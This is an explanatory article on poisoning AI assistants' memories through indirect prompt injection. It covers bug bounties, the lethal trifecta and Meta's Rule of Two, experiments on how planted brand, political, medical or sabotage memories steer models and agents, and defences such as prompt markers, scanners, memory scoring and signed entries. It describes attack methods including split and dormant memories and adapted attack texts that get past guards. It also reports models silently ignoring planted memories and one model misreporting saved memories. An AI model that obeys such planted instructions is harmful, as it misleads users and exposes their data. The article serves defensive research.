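SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* gives the first two amounts. The third is less certain because it appears only in *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000*, from the news aggregator Particle.news. According to the same article, bonuses for quality and novelty can raise a single reward to $30,000. Context manipulation is probably what SecurityWeek describes as persistent manipulation of a victim's AI environment, and a planted memory would fit that description.

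If the aggregator is right, Google pays up to three times as much for a data leak as for context manipulation. But it pays the most for attacks that change a victim's account or data, which TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* describes as the most serious of eight categories. A researcher could argue that a saved memory is part of the victim's account. Google has a separate category for context manipulation, though, so it would probably pay that lower reward unless the memory caused a further change, such as deleted files.

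Google set these amounts more than two years after the first image leaks, so they can't be the reason vendors began with outbound channels. They may still influence which flaws researchers work on.

OpenAI has since narrowed the gap with a separate safety bounty. It accepts reports that don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability, including cases where an attacker's text reliably hijacks a user's agent. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* puts the top reward at $7,500, for severe problems that the researcher can reproduce consistently and knows how to mitigate.

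OpenAI may pay case by case for reports of harms outside the listed categories if there is a direct path to user harm and the report offers "actionable, discrete remediation steps", according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. A planted preference for a broker might qualify, but the researcher would have to show that it harms the user and propose a specific fix. Proposing a fix is easier for a leak because the researcher can often name the missing address check.

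### The cost of asking the user

Vendors advertise memory as effortless. If the assistant asked for permission before every save, as Rehberger recommended to OpenAI and Google, users would have to review each request. Commercial pressure is therefore a plausible reason for the missing confirmation step, but neither company has said so.

In its guide for companies, OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can discourage adoption or push people towards less governed tools. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, said that for people at elevated risk, Lockdown Mode's protection is worth the loss of some functionality.

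Stuckey's comment is about an outbound control, so friction counts against outbound controls as well as write guards. OpenAI checks addresses for all ChatGPT users, who seldom notice, but it made Lockdown Mode optional because the mode disables features they would miss. Users would easily notice a confirmation step for memories, which may be why OpenAI hasn't added one.

A confirmation step might also protect fewer people than its designers hope. In an Anthropic study that Willison describes, 1,053 paid developers worked through sessions with permission prompts, and the testers replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Anthropic published the study in support of auto mode, which it says would have blocked 89% of the commands. Users would see questions about memory much less often than a programming agent's requests, so they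 might read them more carefully, but a false preference looks much less alarming than a dangerous command.

### Stolen data and deletable memories

The best argument for closing outbound channels first is that a user can delete a false memory but can't recall stolen data. OpenAI says in its guide that disclosure "cannot always be undone". It also suggests assessing an agent by its maximum completed effect, the most serious outcome it can produce before somebody or something else has to make a decision.

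By this measure, the server memory from the earlier thought experiment is worse than the broker memory, because the assistant can send the letter to the attacker without the user deciding anything further. With the broker memory, she still has to open the account herself and might compare other brokers first. That gives her a chance to avoid the harm, though the protection is weak if she trusts the assistant's advice.

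Outbound controls also protect users whose memories are already poisoned. When a vendor blocks an image request, the leak stops in every updated app, even if the instruction was saved months earlier. A write guard released the same day would prevent new infections, but the old instructions would stay in place and data would keep leaking. The outbound control is clearly the better one to release first during an active attack.

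But the user can delete a false memory only if she knows it is there. The questions in OpenAI's guide cover which outcomes would be difficult to detect afterwards, as well as which are irreversible. A false preference that produces sensible-looking advice is difficult to detect. If, hypothetically, the user had a 5% chance of noticing it in any given month, she would take 20 months on average to find it. At any low rate of discovery, the delete button does little for her. Deleting the memory also can't reverse a decision she has already made because of it.

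In the same guide, OpenAI lists context and memory poisoning among the attacks that companies deploying agents should test for, because the harmful influence can persist across tasks or users. OpenAI tells them to make sure that persistent context "is isolated and reviewed" and can't silently redirect sensitive actions. It hasn't announced a comparable review step for ordinary ChatGPT memories.

Leaks can't be undone, which is a good reason to stop them first but a much weaker reason for still having no confirmation step more than two years after Rehberger first asked for one.

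### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a set of three conditions that together make an agent vulnerable to data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could be used to steal the data. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. The term describes what vendors were already doing, but it can't have inspired their first repairs, which came before Willison published it in June 2025.

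Under the trifecta, a memory write isn't a danger by itself, so an assistant with a broker memory passes the test if it has no outbound channel. Willison acknowledged this limit in November 2025, when he wrote that the trifecta covers only data theft and that prompt injection can lead to "even nastier risks".

Memory can supply two parts of the trifecta, because genuine memories are private data and poisoned ones are untrusted content. An assistant may therefore have all three parts in a chat where it opens no web pages or emails, because a page planted a memory the week before. A developer who checks only what the assistant reads in the current chat would miss this.

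Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, covers more kinds of harm. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, a person must approve the agent's actions, or the developer must have another reliable way to validate them. Meta gives the example of an email assistant that receives a spam message telling it to forward the user's inbox. The developer could let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A, or run it in a test environment without real mail, which removes B. To restrict C, the developer could require a person to approve each new message or allow messages only to trusted recipients.

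Meta's rule differs from the trifecta mainly in the phrase "change state". An agent can do harm by changing state without sending data anywhere, for example by deleting a file or making a payment. Meta doesn't say whether saving a memory counts as a change of state. *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a post on the security blog mbgsec, guessed that Meta meant only outside actions. The post added that including the agent's internal state would be "crucial" for agents with a persistent scratch pad, where they keep notes for later.

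A chat assistant that summarises a stranger's web page with the user's saved memories in its context already has A and B. If a memory write counts as C, the user would have to approve saving a new memory unless the vendor had another reliable check. Rehberger asked for something close to this in 2024. If a memory write doesn't count, the assistant can save the broker's text without asking. Meta also ranks misinformation in an agent's response among the "lower consequence outcomes" that its rule isn't sufficient to prevent.

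Counting properties within a session creates another problem, because a memory can carry an attack from one session to the next:

1. An agent with no access to private data reads a hostile web page and saves a memory. It has A and C.
2. In a later session, an agent loads that memory, reads the user's private mail and can send messages. It has opened nothing from a stranger, so the developer counts only B and C.

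Each session seems to satisfy the rule, but together they give the attacker everything needed to steal the mail. Meta says a new session starts with a fresh context window, which arguably isn't true of an agent that loads old memories. A developer could close this gap by treating every memory of unknown origin as untrusted input. The second session would then have all three properties and need supervision.

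Willison also questioned the combination used in the first session. Commenting on the forum Hacker News as simonw (2025), he objected that Meta's diagram labels untrustworthy inputs combined with the ability to change state as "safe". He pointed out that this pair can cause harm even without private data, but that an exception for it would spoil the rule's simplicity.

Human approval is also hard to get for a memory manager that works in the background, because the user may not be there to answer. Meta acknowledges that this makes background processes difficult to fit into its rule, and it plans to research oversight agents that could give the approval instead. An attacker might be able to fool those agents too.

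## What harm can a poisoned memory do when no data can leave?

Meta's rule ranks misinformation in an agent's reply among the less serious outcomes. Whether a planted memory belongs in that group depends on how often it changes what an assistant tells users or does for them, and on how they respond. The public evidence is mainly a survey of marketing links, a few demonstrations and one large experiment.

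### Companies that want to be remembered

The best real-world evidence comes from "Summarize with AI" buttons that contain prompts for assistants to remember a company. Microsoft examined 60 days of AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 such prompts from 31 companies.

All the companies were real businesses, and several of the prompts promoted health or finance sites. The most extreme prompts were designed to store a paragraph of advertising copy, including the product's features. The method is easy to reproduce because developers have published free code and plugins that add the buttons to a website. They advertise these tools as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

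Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the text, or whether anyone bought anything as a result. It says only that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and changed over time. Its examples of harm are hypothetical, such as a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier after a biased recommendation. The study shows that businesses are trying to plant memories, but not that they have succeeded or that users have lost money.

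The true number of attempts is probably higher, because the researchers looked at links in email and companies also put the buttons on their websites. Sellers will probably still have a reason to try this, since they lose nothing when a vendor closes an outbound channel.

Microsoft also warns that an assistant may extend its trust in a remembered site to the comments that strangers post there. Tenable had already planted memories through blog comments, so a memory planted to advertise a company's site might also help another attacker who comments there. Microsoft gives no example of this happening.

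### Wrong advice, no answers and altered work

While working on ZombieAgent, Radware altered the medical history ChatGPT had stored about a user, and ChatGPT then gave harmful and misleading medical advice. Radware reports this in one sentence and doesn't say what it changed or what ChatGPT advised. This is evidence that the attack is possible, but not of how often it works or how dangerous the advice was.

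Hidden instructions can also delete memories, so an attacker could do harm by removing a true one, such as a note about a drug allergy. A user who later checked her saved memories for suspicious entries wouldn't find any.

Rehberger's maintenance memory made ChatGPT answer every question with a notice that it was down, which security engineers call a denial of service. The user sees the problem immediately, but the notice gives her a believable reason to wait, so she may not think to check ChatGPT's saved memories.

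A poisoned memory can also steer an agent that edits files or uses other tools with the user's permission. Suppose a personnel manager asks an agent to finish an offer letter, and an attacker has planted a false memory that she wants the clause on protective equipment left out. The agent can remove the clause with the same tool it uses for the rest of the letter. The letter stays on her computer, so an outbound control has nothing to block. Cisco's poisoned coding advice worked in a similar way.

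Radware used the ZombieAgent memory, which made ChatGPT follow instructions in an attacker's email, to steal data. If OpenAI blocked every leak, the attacker might still use an email to make ChatGPT change a shared document or delete a file, if the user's connected apps allowed this without asking her first. Radware didn't report testing such an email.

### An experiment with 700 planted memories

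These demonstrations don't measure how often a poisoned memory has an effect. Pulipaka and colleagues measured this in May 2026 for six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. They built 700 pairs, each with an ordinary document and a memory that an attacker might want to store. The documents included news articles, court decisions, emails, patents and code.

In 500 pairs, the memory was meant to influence what the assistant says, which the researchers call a behaviour goal. Some promoted a brand or smeared its competitor, while others gave the user a political opinion or invented a fact about her, such as a large credit card debt. The other 200 had action goals, meant to influence what an agent does. One raised the number of failed logins needed to set off a security alarm from 5 to 50.

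The researchers reused one attack text, inserting a different memory each time. They developed the text by having a language model write candidates, critique the ones that failed and revise them based on that criticism. The search used none of the six tested models, so an attacker apparently doesn't need to tailor the text to the target model. The text worked about as well when the surrounding document was in one of 20 other languages.

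The researchers then tested the later chats separately. They gave each model poisoned memories for 400 of the goals, whether or not the model had stored them during the attack, because Claude seldom stored the action memories and there would have been too few cases to study. Half of the later chats were about a subject related to the memory and half were not. For behaviour goals, each chat had three to six user messages. For action goals, the model worked on a task in a simulated office built with OpenClaw.

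The table shows how often each model stored the memory when the model itself controlled the memory tool, and how often a poisoned memory in its context influenced a related chat or task.

| Model | Behaviour goals: stored | Behaviour goals: used | Action goals: stored | Action goals: used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 42% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 54% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 69% | 6.5% | 60% |
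| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 83% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 85% | 88.5% | 80% |

These figures come from the paper's main tables. An appendix gives 82.2% instead of 96.2% for DeepSeek's storage of behaviour goals, with no explanation of the difference.

When a separate memory manager did the saving, most storage rates fell. For behaviour goals, the rate fell to 75.0% for GPT-5.5 and 13.6% for Claude. The manager saw only the user's question and the assistant's reply, so the attack worked only if the assistant repeated the attacker's claim and the manager then saved it.

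### How planted memories changed answers

The poisoned memories influenced 42% to 85% of related chats, depending on the model, but only 0% to 6% of unrelated ones, where neither GPT model used the memory at all. A false preference for a broker would therefore seldom affect a conversation about gardening. The attacker loses little, because he profits only when the user asks about brokers.

Retrieval follows the same pattern. The researchers had a separate model pick the memories that seemed useful for the user's question. It picked the poisoned behaviour memory in 90% to 95% of related chats and in 3% to 8% of unrelated ones. So a planted memory can go unused for months, then come up when the user makes the decision the attacker cares about.

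Pulipaka and colleagues report that models often treated an invented illness or money problem in memory as a requirement and fitted their advice to it. Models with a planted brand preference in memory sometimes recommended the brand without being asked. In political conversations, a model could adopt the planted opinion as its starting point.

Averaged over the six models, memories that promoted a product influenced 41.5% of conversations, those containing invented personal facts influenced 40.0%, and those planting political or ideological positions influenced 28.0%. These averages are lower than most figures in the table because they include the unrelated chats. The result for personal facts makes Radware's medical demonstration more believable, although the experiment didn't measure whether the advice was dangerous.

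The researchers rated each conversation from 1 to 4 and counted it as influenced if it scored at least 2, which took only one mild sign of the memory. For GPT-5.5, 54 of the 100 related conversations met that threshold, but the memory clearly shaped the answers in only 37, which scored 3 or 4. The lower figure is probably closer to the number of conversations that would affect a user's choice.

### How planted memories changed actions

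Agents used the poisoned memories in 60% to 89% of related tasks and 6% to 17% of unrelated tasks. The rate in unrelated tasks was higher than for the behaviour memories.

How often poisoned action memories surface in unrelated tasks depends heavily on the retrieval method. When a model chose which memories were useful, it retrieved poisoned ones in at most 19% of unrelated tasks. The researchers also tested the method common in products like Mem0, which retrieves the memories closest in meaning to the request. From a store of 40 to 60 memories, this method ranked the poisoned one among the top five in 98% to 99% of unrelated tasks. The researchers explain that the action memories resembled ordinary work requests, so they seemed close in meaning to almost any task.

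The risk also depended on the kind of work. Agents acting as server administrators followed the planted memory in 27 of 30 tasks, compared with 5 of 54 for agents managing social media. Server administration normally involves running commands and changing settings, so a planted instruction to do the same may look routine.

When an agent didn't follow a planted memory, it usually ignored it without telling the user. GPT-5.5 left the memory unused in 108 of its 200 tasks but openly refused in only 12 of those 108. Claude openly refused in 49 of the 134 tasks where it left the memory unused. Silently ignoring a memory prevents harm in that task, but the user doesn't learn that there is a planted memory to delete. The memory may still affect a later task that it fits better.

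### From a hostile document to a changed answer

The separate rates can be combined to estimate how often a whole attack works. For GPT-5.5 and behaviour goals, the model stored 99.8% of the memories. The retrieval model selected 92% of the poisoned memories in related chats, and a memory in context influenced the conversation 54% of the time. Multiplying the three rates gives

0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54 ≈ 0.50

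An attacker who gets GPT-5.5 to read his document would therefore influence about half of the later conversations on the relevant subject. Counting only clear influence lowers the rate used in this calculation from 0.54 to 0.37, and the share of conversations to about 34%.

Multiplying the stages' separate rates assumes that the stages don't affect one another. Pulipaka and colleagues checked this by following the same memories through the entire attack. Under the looser standard, the attack succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of related conversations, depending on the model. The rate for GPT-5.5 was 58.0%, 8 points above the product of its separate rates. With 100 conversations per model, chance could account for that difference. The paper gives end-to-end results for five models, but not for DeepSeek.

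If a product places every saved memory in every chat, retrieval can't fail, and the estimate for GPT-5.5 rises to 54%. The researchers found the same figure in their end-to-end test.

For action goals, GPT-5.5 carried the attack through to an action in 65.0% of related tasks, compared with 3.0% for Claude. Claude's protection came mainly from not storing the planted memories. It stored 3 of the 100 in this test and then used all three. Three cases are too few for a reliable rate of use, but Claude also used most of the planted memories in related tasks in a larger separate test. Claude's 3.0% attack success rate rose to 8.0% when an attack counted as successful if any of several attack texts worked.

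### Advertising is easier to plant than data theft

The researchers also broke down the storage results by the attacker's goal. The table gives the rates for three of the eight goals, again with the model controlling the memory tool.

| Model | Commercial manipulation | Operational sabotage | Data exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 42.7% | 37.6% | 26.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.8% | 24.5% | 19.7% |
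| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.5% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.6% | 14.3% | 8.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 36.4% | 28.9% | 23.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.0% | 39.9% | 27.3% |

These rates are much lower than the earlier ones because they pool results across three attack texts, one of them weak, and five settings, four of which included a defence. They are useful for comparing goals but don't show how often an attack succeeds against an undefended model.

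Pulipaka and colleagues conclude that commercial manipulation and operational sabotage are among the easiest memories to plant, and data exfiltration among the harder ones. The order was the same for all six models. DeepSeek stored commercial memories twice as often as exfiltration memories, while Claude stored 364 commercial memories in 3,165 attempts and one exfiltration memory in 675. The researchers think safety training makes models more sensitive to an explicit request to send data out than to what looks like a normal preference.

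The comparison is imperfect because the commercial goals and the action goals came with different sets of documents. But the difference also appears between sabotage and exfiltration, which were both action goals. With a separate memory manager, the difference was larger for GPT-5.5, with rates of 35.0% for sabotage and 7.8% for exfiltration.

Blocking exfiltration therefore does not stop the memories that are easier to plant. Training already makes a model somewhat resistant to a memory that contains an instruction to upload files, and an outbound control adds further protection. Neither stops a false brand preference, because it looks harmless to the model and needs no outbound channel.

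The results also give a reason for outbound controls. Once an exfiltration memory was in place, agents followed it more often than any other kind, in 44.4% of tasks for Claude and up to 66.7% for Gemini. The rates for sabotage memories were 30.0% and 48.0%. These rates combine related and unrelated tasks.

The gap between the two goals narrows when the storage and use rates are multiplied. For GPT-5.5, the result is about 10% for both exfiltration (19.7% storage times 51.1% use) and sabotage (24.5% times 42.0%). This estimate is rough because it leaves out retrieval and relies on the pooled storage rates. It suggests that an effective outbound control would prevent a substantial part of the harm from poisoned agents, but that sabotage would remain a problem of similar size.

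### Checks on the live products

The researchers ran most of their tests on imitations of each product, which combined its model with reconstructed instructions and memory tools. To check the imitations, they took attacks that had already succeeded there and tried 25 on each of four live websites. ChatGPT and Claude each stored 24 of the 25 memories, Kimi stored 22 and Gemini stored 16.

The check repeated attacks that had already worked on the imitation, so nearly all of them should have worked again if the imitation was accurate. The numbers therefore shouldn't be read as overall success rates. All six action memories worked again on Claude, for example, but they came from the small minority of attacks that had worked on Claude in the first place. The check supports the storage results for ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi. It doesn't cover retrieval or use, because the researchers didn't report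 any later chats on the live sites.

The results for Gemini are less certain. In several runs it responded that it couldn't form memories, although the feature was on, and in others it reported saving a memory that the researchers couldn't find afterwards.

A product's details can matter as much as its model. When Pulipaka and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 with Claude-style instructions, memory tool and document format, the share of memories it stored fell from 97% to 3%. They had pieced together some of the instructions from leaked copies, so a vendor's actual instructions may be different or may have changed since. The storage rates may therefore be out of date even for products that still use the same models.

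### From a changed answer to a harmed user

The later chats used simulated users. The unrelated conversations opened with user questions from an existing dataset, WildChat, and a language model wrote the follow-up questions. For the related conversations, the model was given the attacker's goal and wrote all the user's messages, steering towards that subject. Another model filtered out conversations that gave the goal away. The results therefore show what happens once a user raises the right subject, but not how often real users would raise it.

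Suppose one in 50 of a user's chats concerns investments. At GPT-5.5's rate of 54%, a planted preference for a broker would affect only about 1% of her chats, but about half of those in which she might choose a broker.

Language models also judged the results. For behaviour goals, the researchers adjusted the judge's instructions using 50 ratings from five people, after which its ratings agreed fairly well with theirs (0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement). For action goals, they checked 80 of the judge's decisions and found two errors, both failed attacks counted as successes. The action judge also counted attempts as successes, including cases where the agent only asked for details it needed to carry out the planted instruction, so some of the actions counted in the 60% to 89% may never have been completed.

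More seriously, the researchers don't report running the same related conversations without the poisoned memory. An assistant asked about kitchen mixers might recommend a well-known brand anyway, and a judge looking for signs of that brand could attribute the recommendation to the memory. The judge was told to be conservative, and invented facts about a user are unlikely to appear by coincidence. But for famous products and common political views, some of the measured influence may not come from the attack.

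The separate tests may also overstate the danger for Claude. To get realistic wording, the researchers asked each model directly to save the attacker's memories. Claude saved only 56.5% of the action memories, so the researchers used another model's version for the rest. Claude's 60% rate of use therefore includes memories it had declined to save.

The experiment could instead understate the danger, because each user met only one hostile document, and a real attacker could plant the same claim in several places. On the other hand, a real user might notice the memory and question it before it did any harm, because when Claude fell for the attack, its reply typically began by announcing that it had saved a memory.

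Neither Pulipaka and colleagues nor Microsoft measured what users do with a biased answer. A person who asks where to open an account may compare fees or ask a friend, and a programmer may spot a changed threshold when reviewing the agent's work. To measure the harm, researchers would have to give people assistants with and without a planted preference and compare the people's decisions.

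## Would guarding the memory write work, and could it replace outbound controls?

A memory that an assistant never stores can't bias its advice or change its actions later. Tests from 2026 suggest that vendors could block most poisoned memories before they are stored without losing many genuine ones, although no guard worked on every model and against every kind of memory. But even a perfect write guard wouldn't stop leaks that involve no planted memory, so it couldn't replace outbound controls.

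### Instructions and markers

The cheapest write guard is a few extra lines in the system prompt. Pulipaka and colleagues tested four versions on assistants that save memories by tool call:

- A plain instruction tells the model not to form memories from instructions in outside content.
- An optimised instruction does the same job in wording that a program has repeatedly revised against attacks that got through.
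- Markers show the model where each outside text begins and ends, and a strict reminder tells it not to form memories from anything between them.
- A combined version uses the plain instruction and the markers together.

Each version was tested against the attack text from the main experiment and an adapted text, which the same search produced with access to the format of the defended prompt. Attackers don't normally see a vendor's prompt, but several have leaked, so a vendor can't rely on keeping it secret.

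The table gives the percentage of behaviour memories (those meant to influence what the assistant says) that each model stored. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the original attack and the second is for the adapted one.

| Model | No defence | Plain instruction | Optimised instruction | Markers | Instruction and markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 96.8 / 93.2 | 0.0 / 2.6 | 69.6 / 84.0 | 16.0 / 26.4 |
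| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 94.6 / 90.4 | 1.2 / 15.2 | 4.6 / 4.8 | 1.8 / 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 21.0 / 6.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 86.6 / 98.8 | 6.2 / 64.6 | 4.8 / 3.2 | 3.4 / 3.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 89.4 / 96.6 | 0.4 / 25.2 | 78.8 / 67.4 | 68.2 / 56.4 |

The plain instruction barely helped the GPT models but stopped every attack on Gemini. The optimised instruction kept storage at zero on Claude and Gemini under both attacks. With the same instruction, the adapted attack raised storage on Kimi from 6.2% to 64.6% and reached 25.2% on DeepSeek (the paper's text gives 21.8%). Under the adapted attack, markers held storage to 3.2% on Kimi but left it at 67.4% on DeepSeek.

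Pulipaka and colleagues call the defences brittle because none works on all models, but a vendor only has to protect its own. With the best defence for each model, the more successful attack worked at most 3.4% of the time on five models and 25.2% on DeepSeek, compared with 64% to nearly 100% without a defence. These figures are optimistic because the best defences were chosen from the same test results, and a real attacker could adapt more than once. A vendor would also have to repeat the tests for every new model, because results can differ between versions. With the same markers, the adapted attack worked 84.0% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 4.8% on GPT-5.5.

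These guards add no prompts for the user. With the plain and optimised instructions, the models kept saving at a high rate when users asked them directly. But direct requests are the easy case, and users could lose useful details from outside text, such as a flight time in a booking email, unless they repeated them in their own words. A user who wants the assistant to learn from a purchasing handbook would be asking for something the system prompt forbids.

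### Scanning documents

A scanner looks for hidden instructions in a document and removes them before the assistant reads it. The best scanner Pulipaka and colleagues tested was built on the open model Gemma-4-26B and scored above 0.96 at locating the attack text. They also trained small classifiers, called probes, on a model's internal activations while it read documents. The probes needed as few as 125 training documents to separate poisoned from harmless documents with a score above 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A vendor could use such a probe because it can read its own model's activations.

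The attack text in those tests was an instruction to save something. Scanners do much worse when the attacker writes a plausible statement instead. Dash and colleagues give the example of a network guide that describes re-entering one's password at a certain outside site as standard procedure.

The researchers tested four existing prompt-injection defences on 3,240 memory attacks and 2,997 harmless examples. They grouped the attacks by whether the text had a recognisable pattern, such as a command to remember something or heavy repetition.

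| Defence | Caught, with a pattern | Caught, without a pattern | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 51.7% | 18.3% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 28.9% | 10.7% | 53.3% |
| CommandSans | 68.3% | 28.3% | 45.0% |
| PromptArmor | 84.4% | 42.5% | 1.0% |

Retraining on memory attacks helped only a little. PIGuard caught more of the attacks without a pattern (46.7%), but its false alarm rate rose to 5.3%. An adapted version of PromptArmor, which uses a large language model as its detector, caught fewer attacks overall than the original. Dash and colleagues conclude that the weakness is structural, because a scanner can't recognise an attack that reads like legitimate content.

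*When Agents Remember Too Much* reports an even wider gap. ChatGPT, used as a PromptArmor-style injection detector, flagged 85% of attack emails that gave orders but 6% of those that stated false facts or made polite requests. DataFilter flagged none of either kind.

Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose 100 out of a million documents are hostile. PromptArmor would catch about 68 of them and flag about 10,000 harmless ones. If the assistant refused to open flagged documents, users would probably turn the scanner off. A vendor could limit the harm from false alarms by letting the assistant read flagged documents but not save anything from them, so the user would lose a memory at most.

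### Scoring each memory

A guard can also judge the candidate memory instead of the document it came from. AM-Sentry, the defence in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, offers three policies of increasing strictness. The loosest has a language model decide whether the memory will be useful. The middle policy has the model score four things between 0 and 1:

- origin o, which is 1 for the user's own statements and 0.2 for an untrusted email
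- trust r, or how reliable the information seems
- type t, which is 1 for an instruction, 0.7 for a workflow, 0.5 for a preference, 0.1 for contact details and 0 for a fact
- utility u, or how useful the memory will be for later tasks

Ordinary code then combines the scores into a usefulness score U and a vulnerability score V:

U = 0.6u + 0.4r

V = t × (1 − o)

The software stores the memory only if U is above 0.4 and V is below 0.6. An instruction from an untrusted email gets V = 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, so the software rejects it. A broker preference from the same email gets V = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which is within the V limit. A fact always meets that limit, whatever its origin, because its type score is 0. If the model also rates the broker preference as essential, U is at least 0.6 even with no trust, and the software stores it. The middle policy therefore blocks commands from untrusted sources but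 can admit false facts and preferences. In the tests, it admitted 70% to 84% of the planted memories when Gemini 2.5 Flash did the scoring.

The strictest policy uses a seven-point checklist and rejects any memory that the model flags as potentially harmful, whatever its source. A second model checks whether the planted text has manipulated the first. This policy let through an average of 15% of the planted memories with three of the four models tested, but 77% with the fourth, the small Llama 3.1 8B. Without a defence, about 60% of attacks changed the agent's behaviour. Adding AM-Sentry's screen at retrieval to the policy brought that share below 12% on the three stronger models and to 20% on Llama. The reduction is large, but smaller than the near-total block that the paper's conclusion claims.

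The defence reduced usefulness only slightly in the researchers' tests. On one of the memory systems they describe in detail, a score for how closely answers matched the reference fell by at most 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those tests used a simulated office week of contacts, deadlines and meetings, so they don't show how the defence affects genuine preferences, which are harder to tell from planted ones. The attackers in the tests also didn't know about the defence.

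A guard's trust scores depend heavily on the model that assigns them. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tried a similar guard, which scores each candidate memory for trust and stores only those with a high score. They tried it on an agent that answers questions about hospital records. Hospital staff share the agent's memory, and the attacker is an ordinary user who wants the agent to return one patient's records in place of another's.

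With GPT-4o-mini, the guard rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones, so the agent remembered nothing. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it stored 82 of 151 candidates, and 54 of those were poisoned. All 82 had the maximum score, so no cutoff could have separated the poisoned ones from the rest. Both models are old, and stronger ones may judge better. But if a vendor reports only how many attacks its guard blocked, the guard may be blocking everything, including harmless entries.

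### Split and dormant memories

A guard that examines one memory at a time can miss an attack that only becomes harmful later. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, tested this on ten language models with 1,227 cases that people had checked by hand. The cases fall into three groups:

- A direct memory is harmful by itself, for example because it gives a false address for a company's server.
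- A split memory arrives in several pieces. One piece might mention that a new server exists, another that it is faster, and a third its address. Each looks harmless, but together they lead the agent to the attacker's server.
- A dormant memory has no effect until a certain task comes up, such as a rule to copy an outside address on the month-end report.

The table shows how often the agent gave the answer the attacker wanted, averaged over the ten models. The last column gives the agent's accuracy when nobody had planted a memory.

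| Defence | Direct | Split | Dormant | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 94.4% |
| Ranking by source reliability at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Consistency check at the write | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 93.7% |
| Language model as judge at the write | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 93.8% |
| Combined defences | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 93.8% |

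Gao and colleagues conclude that no single family of defences covers every stage of the attack. The consistency check removed about nine tenths of the direct attacks but little more than half of the split ones. Ranking memories by the reliability of their source did almost nothing against direct and dormant memories, yet it was the best single defence against split attacks. A split attack needs all its pieces in the same chat, so keeping one piece out is enough to stop it. With write guards in place, 38.6% of the split attacks failed because the agent didn't retrieve every piece. Of the split attacks where the agent did retrieve every piece, 83.6% succeeded.

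The language-model judge cut dormant attacks by about 75% and direct attacks by about 73%, so it handled both about equally well, although the researchers also describe dormant memories as a blind spot for write guards. A capable judge can recognise a rule about the month-end report as suspicious before the month ends, because the condition is written openly in the rule. Split memories are harder to catch because no single piece contains anything suspicious.

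Most of the defences hardly affected accuracy. One exception was a filter for text to which a language model assigns low probability. It lowered accuracy to 61.3% and reduced the overall attack rate from 62.6% to 58.6%. Combining the defences reduced the attack rate to 10.7%. But the researchers fixed the cases in advance, so these figures don't show how well the defences would work against an attacker who adapts to them.

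### Provenance and signatures

All the guards that judge text share a limitation. Sharma (2026) argues in *SMSR* that no fixed filter which looks only at a memory's content and the user's question can guarantee protection at retrieval. For any question, an attacker can write a fluent, on-topic sentence containing a false claim and rewrite it until it passes. The argument rules out a guarantee against an attacker with unlimited attempts, but a filter may still stop most attacks in practice.

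Provenance labels avoid this problem because they don't depend on the memory's content. Dash and colleagues recommend storing the source with each entry, so the software can give entries from untrusted sources less weight or keep them out. A preference that came from a web page would then no longer look like the user's own. Labeling needn't mean losing many memories, since the assistant can keep a fact from a web page and treat it as a claim from that page.

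The label is hard to get right. Dash and colleagues point out that when a model receives text from several sources, it can't reliably tell which statement came from which. If the model assigns the labels, an attacker can try to mislead it about the source. Software could instead give every memory the label of the least trusted source in the chat. That would be reliable, but everything the user says after opening a web page would count as untrusted. A label also only helps if the software acts on it strictly enough. In Gao and colleagues' tests, ranking by source reliability reduced direct attacks by less than two percentage points.

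Sharma's scheme, SMSR, signs memory entries cryptographically. The memory software uses a secret key to compute a short code from each entry and stores the code with the entry. When it retrieves entries, it ignores any without a valid code. This reduced the success rate of attacks that inserted entries straight into the database from between 93% and 100% to zero. It might also have stopped Cisco's attack on Claude Code's memory files, provided the hostile script couldn't reach the key.

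Signing doesn't stop indirect prompt injection, because the assistant writes the poisoned memory itself through the normal route, and the software signs it like any other entry. SMSR adds a second step. The software retrieves the m signed entries closest to the user's question, draws k of them at random, and has the model answer from those alone. It does this five times. Another model labels each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the most common label determines which answer the user gets.

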